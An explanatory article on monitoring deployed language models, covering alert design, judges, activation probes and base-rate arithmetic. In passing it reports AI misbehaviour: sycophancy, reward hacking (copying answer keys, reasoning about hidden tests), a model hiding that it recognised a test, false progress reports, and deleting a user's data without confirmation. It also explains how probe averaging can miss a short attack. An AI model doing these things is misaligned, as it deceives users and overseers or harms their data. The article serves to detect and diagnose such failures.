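# From AI Incident Alerts to Diagnosis: How Monitoring of Deployed Models Shows What Failed and Guides the Response

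## What an alert about a deployed model has to tell its reader

Companies that run AI models for the public keep monitoring them after release. Automated evaluators review some or all of the conversations and send an alert to an engineer or another program when something looks wrong. This monitoring is necessary even if a model was tested before release. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a study from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) point out that testers mostly work in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do, and that a model may give different answers to the same request.

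Monitoring deployed models is a young practice. At workshops that NIST held in 2025, experts complained that standards were missing and that it was unclear what to measure. One participant found it unclear "what the plan is for when an anomaly is detected". This is partly an organisational problem, but it is also partly a problem with the alert itself, because a person who learns only that an anomaly exists has very little to base a plan on.

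### What is actually deployed

The model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, produced by training, though people also use "the model" to mean the whole system they talk to. Servers load the weights and use them to compute the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Software called the harness assembles each request to the model, keeps the conversation history, and chooses settings such as how long the model may reason. It puts a system prompt, which contains the company's standing instructions, before the user's message, and may add documents retrieved from a database. The harness also offers tools, which are functions such as a web search or a payment call. The model can invoke a tool by writing a request in a set form, which the harness then carries out.

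*LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) follows a typical request through eight stages. The user sends a prompt. The client software looks up the available tools and passes a combined prompt to the model, which may draw on retrieved documents and stored memory. The model returns an interim response with a plan for using tools. The client runs the tools, collects the results and builds a final prompt. The model then writes the final response, and the client delivers it. The middle stages can repeat many times, and the user sees only the first and last stages.

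A fault can enter at nearly any of these points, and recent incidents include examples of most of them. In 2025 OpenAI traced the sycophancy of a version of GPT-4o (its habit of agreeing with users and flattering them) to training, so the fault was in the model's weights. New reward signals, the scores from which a model learns what to produce, had weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check.

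In August and September of that year, users of Anthropic's Claude models saw only that the answers had become worse. The fault was in the servers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a routing error that sent ordinary requests to servers configured for very long inputs, a misconfiguration that put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and a compiler bug that sometimes excluded the most probable next token.

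Users saw worse answers again in March and April 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the problem to three changes the company made to the software around the model, mainly in its coding agent. The weights and the servers were fine. On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort. On March 26, it shipped code meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for an hour, but a bug cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. On April 16, it added a line to the system prompt that capped the text between tool calls at 25 words.

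Retrieved documents can go wrong too. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, gives the case of a model that repeats outdated regulations because the index it searches is stale. The user gets a wrong answer, much as if the model had made the regulation up. The repairs have nothing in common, though: retraining for one fault, a corrected routing rule for another, a deleted line of prompt, a refreshed index. Someone who had only the bad answers from all these cases would struggle to sort them by cause. (The stray Thai characters are perhaps an exception, since a stale index or a bad prompt would seldom produce them.)

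### Why ordinary monitoring misses these faults

Engineers who run large web services have long monitored a standard set of signals. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on keeping services reliable, lists four "golden signals": latency (how long a request takes), traffic, errors, and saturation (how full the system is). These reveal many failures in conventional software. For example, a database that refuses connections produces error codes, and an overloaded machine responds slowly.

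A language model with a fault in its harness still returns fluent text, on time, with an HTTP success code. The March 4 change was meant to cut long waits, so a latency chart would even have shown it as an improvement. The March 26 bug did affect the operational numbers because it also caused cache misses, and Anthropic believes this is why some users saw their usage limits drain faster than expected. But the faster drain would not have shown that the model was forgetting things.

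Google's chapter counts a success code returned with the wrong content as an error, and says that only an end-to-end test can catch it. Such a test is easy enough to write for a web page, because the engineer knows what the page should contain, but for an open-ended conversation there is often no reference answer to compare against. Rao and colleagues list this lack of reference answers among the main barriers to functionality monitoring, which checks whether the system still works as intended. They distinguish it from operational monitoring, which checks whether the system still delivers consistent service. The golden signals belong almost entirely to operational monitoring.

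Bajaj, an independent researcher, classified 36 publicly documented incidents and counted 53% as silent, meaning that they came to light only through an audit, a complaint or a manual review, typically weeks or months later. This figure is not a reliable estimate of the rate for AI systems in general, because the cases come largely from court records, regulators' files and published postmortems. One of them is the British Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which few people would call AI. The sample also excludes silent failures that nobody discovered.

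### Detection and diagnosis

Detecting a failure means learning that something is wrong, while diagnosing it means learning what is wrong, where, since when and for whom. Google draws nearly the same distinction when it asks of any monitoring system "what's broken, and why?" It adds that in a system with several layers, the same problem can be a symptom to one person and a cause to another. For the people who answer user complaints about Claude Code, the lost reasoning history was the cause of the forgetful answers, but for the engineers who maintain the harness it was a symptom of a few lines of code that cleared the history too often. Diagnosis therefore has to reach the layer where somebody can make a repair.

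The server faults at Anthropic in 2025 show how far diagnosis can lag behind detection. Users began to complain in early August, and by the end of the month the complaints were frequent enough for Anthropic to open an investigation. On August 29, a routine load balancing change began to send many more requests to the wrong servers. The share of Sonnet 4 requests affected rose from 0.8% at the start of the month to 16% in the worst hour of August 31. Complaints jumped on the 29th, but the engineers did not immediately connect them with the change. The routing was also "sticky", meaning that a user who had landed on a wrong server tended to stay there, while others noticed nothing, so the reports contradicted one another. Counting complaints by server pool might have shown the pattern sooner, but the company's privacy controls, which restrict when engineers may look at conversations, made that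 kind of tracing harder.

In 2026 the same thing happened with the harness. Three changes affected different users on different dates, and Anthropic said their combined effect looked like "broad, inconsistent degradation". At first, neither the company's evaluations nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems.

Research on monitoring has the same gap. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, reviewed 94 academic and practitioner sources and found that software now does most of the detecting, while investigation and response still depend heavily on people. None of the sources covered a production system from end to end, as tracing a fault across layers would require. There is also little evidence that the methods work. Of the 78 sources that presented an approach or a tool, 45 offered no formal evaluation and only nine tested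 theirs in live production. Some newer work aims at both detection and diagnosis. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, uses reasoning models to detect misbehavior from users' reactions and to work out from the same conversations what the misbehaving model did.

### The vocabulary

A signal is any measurement of a deployed model's behaviour, such as an evaluator's score or the rate of complaints. An alert is a signal that has crossed a threshold and goes to a person or system expected to act on it. An incident is an event in which the model's behaviour caused harm, or could have, and which needs a managed response. Most alerts do not become incidents. In NIST's standard guidance, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) recommend that an organisation write down its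 criteria for an incident beforehand and declare one when events meet them. Their definition of an incident covers threats to information systems and breaches of law or policy. The definition here is broader because a case such as a chatbot that flatters its users fits theirs poorly.

Four quantities describe how far to trust a detector. Recall is the share of real failures that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are real failures, so it is the most important of the four to the person who has to open those cases. The base rate is the share of all examined cases that are real failures. Precision depends heavily on the base rate. When a failure is very rare, even a detector with a low false-alarm rate can send mostly false alerts.

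The specificity of an alert, as used here, is how precisely it identifies what failed. In statistics, the word instead means the share of harmless cases that a detector correctly leaves alone, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Specificity in the sense used here is separate from truth, since a very specific alert can be false and a true one can be so vague that it is nearly useless.

### One failure, two alerts

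In an invented example, an online shop runs a support assistant in several languages, and refunds above €50 need approval from a member of staff. One afternoon the assistant starts telling German-speaking customers that the shop has paid their refund when the refund tool has returned only "pending approval". Within three hours it handles 2,000 conversations, and an evaluator flags 43 of them for this false statement. The share of conversations that the shop's general evaluator marks as satisfactory falls from 96% to 94%.

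The on-call engineer could receive this alert: "Quality score down 2%."

The alert is true, and the engineer cannot safely ignore it. (In April 2026, Anthropic added a single line to its system prompt that lowered the score on one evaluation by 3%, and the company reverted the change as soon as it saw the result.) But a ruder tone, a slower search tool or a change in the evaluator could produce the same alert. An engineer who opens conversations at random will read about fifty before finding the failure. Even among conversations with bad scores, two in three have an older, unrelated problem.

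Or the engineer could receive this one:

| Field | Content of the alert | Decision it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Assistant informs customers that a refund is paid while it still awaits approval | Which team to call |
| Rule broken | "Confirm a refund only after the tool returns 'completed'" | Whether this is a failure or a matter of taste |
| Quoted evidence | Tool result: "pending approval". Reply, in translation: "We have paid your refund of €84" | Whether to believe the alert |
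| Severity | High: customers may spend money they do not have; a correction can still reach them | Whether to wake someone tonight |
| Affected slice | 41 of 160 refund conversations in German; 2 of the 1,840 others | How much of the service to restrict |
| First occurrence | 14:05 today; only isolated flags in the month before | Which changes to suspect, and which customers to contact |
| Versions in use | Model and refund tool unchanged for three weeks; new German system prompt since 13:50 | What to roll back |
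| Detector's known error rate | On test conversations: recall 90%, false-alarm rate 0.1% | Whether to act at once or have a person check first |

A slice is a part of the traffic that shares some property, here language and topic, and it changes the reader's understanding of the failure more than any other field. It shows that a two-point fall across the service is a failure in one out of four German refund conversations. The two flags elsewhere are about what a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would produce without any failure, so the shop can probably stop refunds in German and leave the rest running. The detector finds nine failures in ten (its recall), so it has probably missed four or five, and the shop should write to every German-speaking customer who asked for a refund that afternoon, flagged or not. Bajaj argues for recording the scope of a failure (its "blast radius", on a scale from a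 single request to the public) separately from its severity, because the same kind of fault may affect one request or a whole group of users.

Google advises keeping alert rules simple, and its engineers avoid "magic" systems that try to detect causes automatically. This is sound advice, and the detailed alert mostly follows it. A program can look up the versions, dates and counts. Only the behaviour, the rule and the severity require judgement, and a person can check that judgement against the quoted evidence in a minute. The alert gives two times, fifteen minutes apart, and leaves the reader to infer whether the new prompt caused the failure. Vague alerts can make real problems harder to find. The team behind Google's Bigtable storage service once received so many that it spent its time looking for the few that needed action, and often missed the problems that did affect users.

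### From alert to response

The decisions in the table fall at different stages of incident response. Responders detect the failure; triage it, which means checking that it is real and judging how urgent it is; contain it, which means limiting the harm; diagnose it; fix it; and review what happened to prevent a recurrence. In practice, they don't always follow this order. Earlier NIST guidance described a closed cycle in which the lessons came at the end. Nelson and colleagues dropped that cycle because recovery now often takes weeks or months and other teams need the lessons sooner. Responders can also contain a failure before they know its cause, and sometimes they never fully diagnose it. In September 2025, when Anthropic withdrew the change that had exposed the compiler bug, it included Sonnet 4, although its engineers had not managed to reproduce the bug on that model.

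## How evaluators name the behaviour that failed

The refund alert was useful mainly because it named a behaviour, cited the rule the behaviour broke and quoted the words that showed it. A program has to extract all this from a transcript. Companies mostly use fixed rules, which are ordinary code; judges, which are language models that score a transcript against written criteria; and activation probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal numerical state while it runs. These detectors differ greatly in cost and in how much an engineer can learn from their alerts.

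### Fixed rules

A fixed rule returns yes or no, and one can easily detect the Thai characters that appeared in Claude's English answers in 2025. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, puts Thai in a single block, so a program can flag any reply that contains a character from that block when the user's message and the retrieved documents contain none. The rule needs an exception for translation requests, and probably another for people who ask how to write "thank you" in Thai. It takes almost no compute to run on every reply and gives the same verdict every time, and the alert can print the offending character and its position.

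Rules also work well for anything the harness records in a fixed form, such as a payment call without an approval number. They do badly when the failure depends on what a sentence means. For example, a rule that searches refund conversations for "we have paid" will miss "the money is on its way" and wrongly flag "we have paid close attention to your case".

*Diagnosing Evidence Utilization in Long-Context and Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2026) used rules to sort the failures of models that answer from documents into six types, then had people label 300 of the same cases. After the annotators resolved their disagreements, the rule-based labels matched theirs in 154 cases, just over half. The paper reserves the rule-based labels for describing large groups of failures and warns against treating them as the true cause of any single one. An alert is usually about a single failure or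 a small cluster, so labels that are wrong about half the time would often lead engineers to look for the problem in the wrong place.

### Judges and what they need

What a judge can find depends on what its operator gives it. If the shop's judge saw only the assistant's last message, it could not tell that the refund was still pending, because the evidence is in the tool result. So a judge usually receives the trace or a large part of it, the written criteria, any reference material and a form to fill in. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about policy. The chatbot's judge received three worked examples of scoring and the passages retrieved for the chatbot, so that it could check whether an answer kept to them.

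The criteria matter at least as much. The shop's rule is "Confirm a refund only after the tool returns 'completed'". An engineer could paste that into a prompt and ask for a score from 1 to 10, but the result would be hard to interpret. It is better to break the rule into questions that each have a short answer, and to demand a quotation with every answer:

| Question for the judge | Answer | Quotation |
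|---|---|---|
| Did the assistant tell the customer that a refund was paid? | Yes | "We have paid your refund of €84" |
| Had the refund tool returned "completed" by then? | No | "pending approval" |
| Did a later message correct the statement? | No | None |
| Did the customer mention a plan that depends on the money? | Yes | "Good, then I can pay the electrician" |

A few lines of code combine the answers. A "yes" to the first question and a "no" to the second is a breach, however polite and helpful the rest of the conversation was. The other two answers help set the severity.

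The quotations let a person check the verdict quickly. A program can also check that each quotation appears in the transcript and discard the verdict if one does not, which removes evidence the judge made up. The program cannot catch a genuine quotation that fails to support the verdict, a common problem discussed again below. If an engineer disagrees with the alert, the cited rule helps them see whether the judge misread the conversation or the rule is badly written. These problems need different repairs.

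Even a well-documented verdict is only a reason to investigate. OpenAI monitors some customers' agents for departures from the user's instructions. *Misalignment monitoring*, its guide for those customers, explains that a flag means the agent's actions need review. A flag does not establish that the agent acted against its instructions.

Evaluators should score severity separately from whether the rule was broken, and each point on the scale needs a description. For the shop, 1 might be clumsy wording, 4 a customer who has to write in again, and 7 a customer who loses money for good. It also helps to score confidence separately. Otherwise, a judge that is unsure whether a catastrophic failure happened could return a middling severity score, which the engineer would read as a mild failure that certainly happened.

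### One overall score or many narrow ones

Comparing judges with people takes some care, because two labellers can agree often by chance. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) tested whether computer-using agents could recover from an earlier error, and had both people and a judge decide whether each of 245 attempts passed. The people and the judge each passed 29 attempts, but only 22 attempts were passed by both, so the matching totals overstate how well they agreed.

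The two still agreed on 231 of the 245 attempts, or 94.3%. But most attempts were failures, and two labellers who handed out 29 passes each at random would have agreed on about 79.1%. Cohen's kappa (κ), the usual measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ is (0.943 − 0.791) / (1 − 0.791), or about 0.73, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

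The same judge also answered 4,390 narrow questions about these attempts, around 18 for each, and agreed with people on 90.5% of them. So narrow questions did not obviously make the judge more accurate. But if the judge wrongly passes an attempt, an engineer can go through the 18 or so answers to find the wrong one, which isn't possible when the judge gives only an overall "pass".

Narrowness seems to help accuracy when the judge can find the answer in the text in front of it. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, the judge and the human raters reached a κ of 0.400 on whether the chatbot's answers kept to the retrieved passages, but only 0.144 on whether the answers were correct. The judge also scored correctness higher, averaging 1.442 out of 2 against the raters' 1.240. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) found something similar for explanations of software failures. Its judges tracked people's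 ratings well on whether an explanation identified the cause and suggested an action, and less well on whether it was brief enough. The test was small, with 24 explanations and 12 participants, and the participants were not unanimous about brevity on any item, so it is hard to blame the judges for the weaker match there.

Judges can also give different verdicts on the same case. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) compares systems that answer questions about the EU's AI Act. A human reviewer checked 50 of the judge's decisions and agreed with all of them, but three runs of the judge had produced different verdicts in two of those cases. With the other verdict in those two cases, agreement would have been 96%. The difference is small, but running the judge more than once on the same transcript reveals it, and an alert could include how the verdicts split.

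Adding more narrow questions increases the overall false-alarm rate, though. If a judge answers twenty questions about every conversation, each with a 1% false-alarm rate and independent errors, about 18% of harmless conversations will trigger at least one flag. A team that adds a question after every incident will therefore get more false alarms unless it also raises thresholds or retires old questions.

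### Activation probes

Running a judge on every conversation is expensive, since it means paying for a second language model to read everything that the first one read and wrote. A probe avoids most of this cost by reusing numbers that the monitored model has already computed. While a model processes a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations, often several thousand of them. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe the baseline method as logistic regression on the activations of one layer:

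p = σ(w·h + b)

The list h holds the activations, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, and b is a constant added to that sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts the total into a number between 0 and 1, which is used as the probability that the behaviour is present. For example, with three activations h = (2, −1, 0.5), weights w = (1.5, 0.5, −1) and b = −1, the product is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 2. Adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73.

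Engineers learn the weights w from labelled examples. They run the model on texts that show the behaviour (y = 1) and texts that do not (y = 0), save the activations, and start with arbitrary weights. For each example, they compute p and change w by a small multiple of (y − p)h. If the example above shows the behaviour, y − p is 0.27, so w moves slightly towards h and the next similar example will score higher. If it does not, y − p is −0.73 and w moves away from h. After many passes, w points in the direction that best separates the two groups. This training does not change the monitored model.

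Good labels are scarce, so many teams write synthetic examples and some pay for human review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, created its *MALT dataset of natural and prompted behaviors* (2025) because it had begun to use language models as monitors and had no reliable labels to check them against.

A probe scores each token in a conversation, and evaluators need a way to combine those scores. Averaging them can miss a short attack in a long input. Suppose that the 20 tokens of an attack score 8 each, harmless tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt with an average above zero. In a 100-token prompt the average is 0.8, so the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token prompt containing the same attack, the average is −0.98, so the probe misses it. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in probes built at Google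 DeepMind to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. One of its solutions was to use the highest token score instead of the average, so that the length of the surrounding text doesn't hide a short harmful passage. Google DeepMind has since deployed such probes. They look for misuse by users rather than misbehaviour by the model, but averaging dilutes high scores in the same way in both cases.

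Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, built probes for a kind of misbehaviour by the model itself called reward hacking. A model reward hacks when it takes a shortcut to a high score without doing the task, for example by copying an answer key. For *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (September 2026), Goodfire tested three open-weight models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) on three common benchmarks for agents. It found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of the runs, depending on the model and benchmark. These rates are startling, but they cover a fairly broad range of behaviour, including reasoning about hidden tests and reproducing a memorised solution when told to solve the problem independently.

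To find an internal signal of this behaviour, Goodfire applied a method called difference in means to simple synthetic examples of code. The method averages the activations over examples that show the behaviour and subtracts the average over examples that do not. The resulting direction can serve as w. Goodfire then searched internet text for the passages that activated this direction most strongly. They included a description of computers that manufacturers design to do well on speed tests and little else, and an account of a mapping program that cheated by hiding information in an image. This is decent evidence that the direction is related to gaming a measure and is not just a quirk of the synthetic code.

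Goodfire reports that the probes caught hacks that language models missed when reading the model's written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. The company proposes using them to pause a run while the hack is still in progress. Their performance on ordinary traffic is less clear. At least half of the runs in these benchmarks contained the behaviour, but it should be far rarer in most deployed products, so precision would be lower there. The internet passages are texts *about* cheating, which suggests that a probe along this direction might well flag a model that is helping a student with an essay on exam fraud.

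Other probes do make mistakes of this kind. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm. Their blog post on the work lists failures they provoked on purpose. The sentence "I took my food delivery via the emergency exit" was classified as high-stakes, apparently because of the word "emergency", and jokes about serious subjects lowered the score.

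The case for probes is mainly that they need far less computation. Goodfire calls a second language model "prohibitively expensive" as a monitor at this scale, citing a recent Anthropic investigation that covered 481 million transcripts. A linear probe on 8,000 activations needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a judge with ten billion active weights needs about 20 billion, roughly a million times as many. McKenzie and colleagues report a similar saving over medium-sized language models that performed about as well. Kramár and colleagues report that their more elaborate probes reduce computation by a factor of over 10,000. Probes can also work in a commercial product. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes probes that find personal data in the traffic of Rakuten's AI agents about as well as judges do.

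A company that rents its model through another company's interface usually cannot see the activations, but it may still be able to avoid using a judge for most of its traffic. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small separate model to turn the text of an agent's run into a list of numbers, then applied a linear probe to those numbers. With the threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate, their detector found 83% of the reward hacks in the test data, compared with 71% for a judge, and cost about one ten-thousandth as much per run. Over all possible thresholds, the two performed almost equally well.

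Both kinds of probe give a score for one concept that their builders chose beforehand, but no explanation. If the probe scores each token, an alert can point to the passage where the score jumped, which saves a lot of reading. But the probe doesn't identify a rule that was broken, and its score doesn't distinguish a model that cheats from one that discusses cheating, so a person or a judge still has to read the passage.

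Evaluators may eventually be able to learn more from a model's activations. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) describes training one language model to put an activation into words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases in which the model had apparently recognised that it was being tested but had not said so. However, the training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions, so for now an engineer should probably treat a description as a lead to confirm by other means.

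### Failures that nobody listed

Every detector so far looks for something that a person thought of in advance. Sheahan's study at OpenAI starts instead from users' reactions. When a model fails them, users often complain, repeat the question or grow discouraged, even if they never work out what went wrong.

Reasoning models acting as judges first search past ChatGPT conversations, from users whose settings allow this use, for points where the user's mood worsens. They then assess whether the assistant did anything wrong that might have caused the change, and support their diagnosis with quotations. Finally, models cluster the diagnoses to find common themes. OpenAI uses sentiment only to guide the search, not as a training target, which is sensible because a model trained to keep people cheerful would learn to flatter them.

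In one conversation that the judges picked out, the assistant kept promising to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and gave delivery times. The user waited for hours and asked it to hurry before learning that the work did not exist. The judge concluded that the assistant's progress reports were false because they contradicted one another. The diagnosis could cite a rule, since OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's public document on how its models should behave, requires honesty.

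In another exchange, a user asked for an Excel macro to delete some data but didn't make clear whether to delete a few cells or whole rows. The assistant wrote code that deleted whole rows, without asking which the user meant or suggesting a backup. The user ran it and lost all of their data. The user's next message revealed the failure. A judge that saw only the request and the code might easily have passed the exchange, because the code fit one of the request's two possible meanings.

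Conversations in which the mood worsened were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of the Model Spec. This makes them a better place to look than a random sample, but most may still contain no violation. If 1% of other conversations contain one, only about 2% of these do. The mood can also worsen because people get bad news or correct answers they did not want.

Sheahan tested the judges on a mixture of real conversations and deliberate attempts by people to make the models misbehave, with more failures than normal traffic contains. The judges rated severity from 0 (nothing wrong) to 7 (the worst), and the study compared their ratings with those of human experts. It also measured F1, which combines precision and recall in one number:

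F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. A judge that flags everything has a recall of 100%, but if 2% of conversations contain a failure, its precision is 2% and its F1 is about 4%. GPT-5 did better than OpenAI's older reasoning model o3, and o3 did better than the still older o1, both on F1 and on how closely their severity ratings followed the experts'. Most of the gain in F1 came from higher recall. Sheahan concludes that o1, released little more than a year before the study, was not good enough for this work.

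The clusters also reproduced differences between GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 that users and OpenAI's own tests had already found, such as GPT-5's less colloquial tone and fewer untrue statements. The method therefore evidently picks up real differences between models. However, recovering known differences is easier than finding unknown ones, and the study does not estimate how many unknown failures remain.

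Many failures must occur in conversations that end happily. A person who heard from the sycophantic GPT-4o of 2025 that their business plan was brilliant had no reason to sound annoyed, and neither does anyone who believes a wrong answer. Harm to a third person may not affect the user's mood either. In one of Sheahan's examples, a user asked for help with a message that begged someone for a gift card, a common pattern in romance scams. The judges found it only because the user's own draft sounded distressed, which Sheahan calls "a fortunate catch". Agents that work for hours with nobody watching produce no user reactions.

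The doubled rate can be used to estimate roughly how large this blind spot is. If the mood worsens in 10% of conversations, and violations are twice as common in those, they make up about 18% of all conversations with violations. In the other 82%, the mood doesn't worsen. The 10% is invented, but the share stays well below half for any plausible figure. A company that searches by sentiment therefore also needs to judge a random sample of the conversations its search leaves out.

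### Categories that people can use

A cluster of failures becomes useful to responders once it has a name and someone can say which new failures belong in it. A list of these names is a failure taxonomy. Its categories should not overlap, or any overlaps should be stated. A person should be able to tell from the transcript whether a category applies, and each category needs an owner.

Overlap between failure categories does more damage than one might expect. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) set out to measure how often models identify an important detail in a maths problem and then drop or misuse it, which the paper calls "compositional collapse". A related category, "reasoning drift", covered answers that start correctly and go wrong at a later step. A judge examined 2,316 answers from twelve models in eleven languages and quoted evidence for each category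 it found. Software then checked the categories in a fixed order and gave each failure the first label that fitted. Collapse came out as the most common failure in all twelve models.

But half of the failures (775 of 1,546) had evidence for more than one category, nearly always collapse and drift. When Beesetty tested for drift first, drift became the most common failure in eleven of the twelve models. Across all six possible orders, the share of failures labelled collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4%. The ranking on a dashboard of "top failure types" could therefore reverse just because someone reordered the checks in the code. Teams can easily avoid this by recording every label that applies and counting each one separately. If an alert must carry a single label, the team can choose the order deliberately, for instance by testing for the most harmful category first.

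Beesetty then asked native speakers of the eleven languages to check 179 of the transcripts. They agreed with the judge almost perfectly on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.932), but hardly at all on whether a wrong answer was a case of collapse (κ = 0.093). A second group of native speakers agreed with the first at κ = 0.659, excluding the cases they found unclear, so people could recognise collapse reasonably well. The problem was the judge's instructions. When the same model received the human reviewers' instructions word for word, its agreement with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. Requiring the original judge to quote evidence for every label had not prevented the problem.

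Agreement can vary just as much within one taxonomy. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), two people who labelled the same answers agreed very closely (κ = 0.906). Two passes by language-model judges over 600 answers agreed on 71.3% of them. Agreement was about 80% or more where the failure had an obvious structural sign, but only 7.7% for "overcounting", in which a model carries on calculating after it has reached the right answer, and zero for an early error that quietly spreads through later steps. An alert needs to give the error rate for its own category, because the judge's overall reliability would badly mislead anyone who received one of the rarer labels.

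Sometimes a judge and human evaluators disagree because of a fault in the evaluation material rather than an error by either. Beesetty's judge reported collapse more often than the native speakers did, and most of the excess came from two test problems whose Bengali and Chinese translations had lost a clause that the answer depended on. The models solved the problems as translated, but the reference answers belonged to the originals, and the judge recorded the mismatch as faulty reasoning. Deployed monitors can fail the same way if the judge and the assistant are given different versions of the policy document.

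The owner of a category is better understood as the team that looks first and is responsible for passing the problem on, because naming a behaviour does not settle who can fix it, as the case of the outdated regulations showed. *Large language models require a new form of oversight* (Kellogg, Ye and colleagues, 2025) recommends that hospitals decide in advance who is accountable for finding root causes, and that they group failures by the ability involved, such as summarising or translating, across all the tasks that use it. In its hypothetical example, a hospital uses a model to write discharge summaries, visit notes and instructions for patients. Each task has a few flags for missing information, too few to worry about. Grouped as failures of summarising, the flags show that the model drops information whenever the input exceeds a certain length, so the hospital can shorten the input for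 all three tasks.

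## How often an alert is right, and how anyone can know

The detector behind the refund alert had a recall of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. About one in four German refund conversations that afternoon contained the failure, so nearly every flag among them was correct. If the shop used the same detector to look for a failure that almost never happens, nearly all its flags would be false alarms.

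### The base-rate calculation

In this hypothetical example, an assistant handles 10 million sessions a day, and in 100 of them it does something seriously bad, such as deleting a user's files without permission. The detector has the same error rates as before.

| | Truly bad | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 10,000 | 10,090 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,989,900 | 9,989,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

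Only 90 of the 10,090 alerts are real, a precision of 0.9%. A reviewer would open about 112 alerts for each real failure found, even though the detector flags only one harmless session in a thousand.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the general relation. With b for the base rate, r for recall and f for the false-alarm rate:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

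The top is the share of all sessions that are bad and flagged, and the bottom adds the share that are harmless and flagged. The same relation is easier to think about as odds:

real alerts / false alerts = (b / (1 − b)) × (r / f)

Here r/f is 900, so a flag multiplies the odds of a real failure by 900. The odds started at about 1 to 100,000, so a flag raises them to only about 1 to 111, even though a factor of 900 is strong evidence by most standards.

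The inputs differ a lot in how much they can change the result:

| Change to the example | Precision |
|---|---|
| None | 0.9% |
| Recall rises from 90% to 100% | 1.0% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.01% | 8.3% |
| False-alarm rate falls from 0.1% to 0.001% | 47% |
| Failure becomes ten times as common | 8.3% |

Perfect recall would barely improve precision, because recall was already high. Lowering the false-alarm rate helps much more, because it can fall by a factor of a hundred or more, and precision rises almost proportionally while precision is low. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one in 111,000 harmless sessions.

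A team can raise the base rate among the sessions it examines by checking only those where the failure is possible. Suppose that only 200,000 of the 10 million sessions give the assistant permission to delete anything. All 100 failures must be among them, so a detector run only on those sessions produces 90 real alerts and about 200 false ones, a precision of 31%. The gain is smaller if the false alarms were already concentrated in those sessions. This is quite likely, since the harmless sessions that look most like a bad deletion are those where the assistant correctly deleted something.

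The calculation is also a reason to distrust any precision figure from a test set. If half of the test cases are failures, this detector has a precision of 99.9%. The F1 scores in Sheahan's study have the same weakness because the test data contained a high proportion of failures. Recall and the false-alarm rate carry over to deployment better, but only if the test cases resemble the real ones.

### Where to set the threshold

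Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to choose the score at which it becomes an alert. Lowering this threshold raises recall and the false-alarm rate together. The rates below are invented, but the pattern is typical:

| Threshold | Recall | False-alarm rate | Real alerts a day | False alerts a day | Precision | Reading time at 3 minutes per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 97% | 1% | 97 | 100,000 | 0.1% | 5,000 hours |
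| Medium | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% | 500 hours |
| High | 60% | 0.005% | 60 | 500 | 11% | 28 hours |
| Very high | 30% | 0.0002% | 30 | 20 | 60% | 2.5 hours |

The reading time needed to find each additional real failure is a better basis for choosing a threshold than precision. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one brings in 30 more real failures and 9,500 more false alerts, or about 16 hours of reading for each extra failure. Moving from medium to low brings in seven more, at about 640 hours each. A company might gladly spend 16 hours to find a case of deleted files but refuse to spend 640.

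The table's figures also hold only if reviewers never make mistakes. A reviewer who has just dismissed a hundred alerts in a row has good reason to expect the next one to be false, and will probably read it faster. If reviewers of the medium queue dismiss one real failure in five, the company's effective recall falls from 90% to 72%. Past some point, lowering the threshold may reduce the number of failures found, because reviewers with more alerts to read become less careful and dismiss more real failures than the extra alerts catch.

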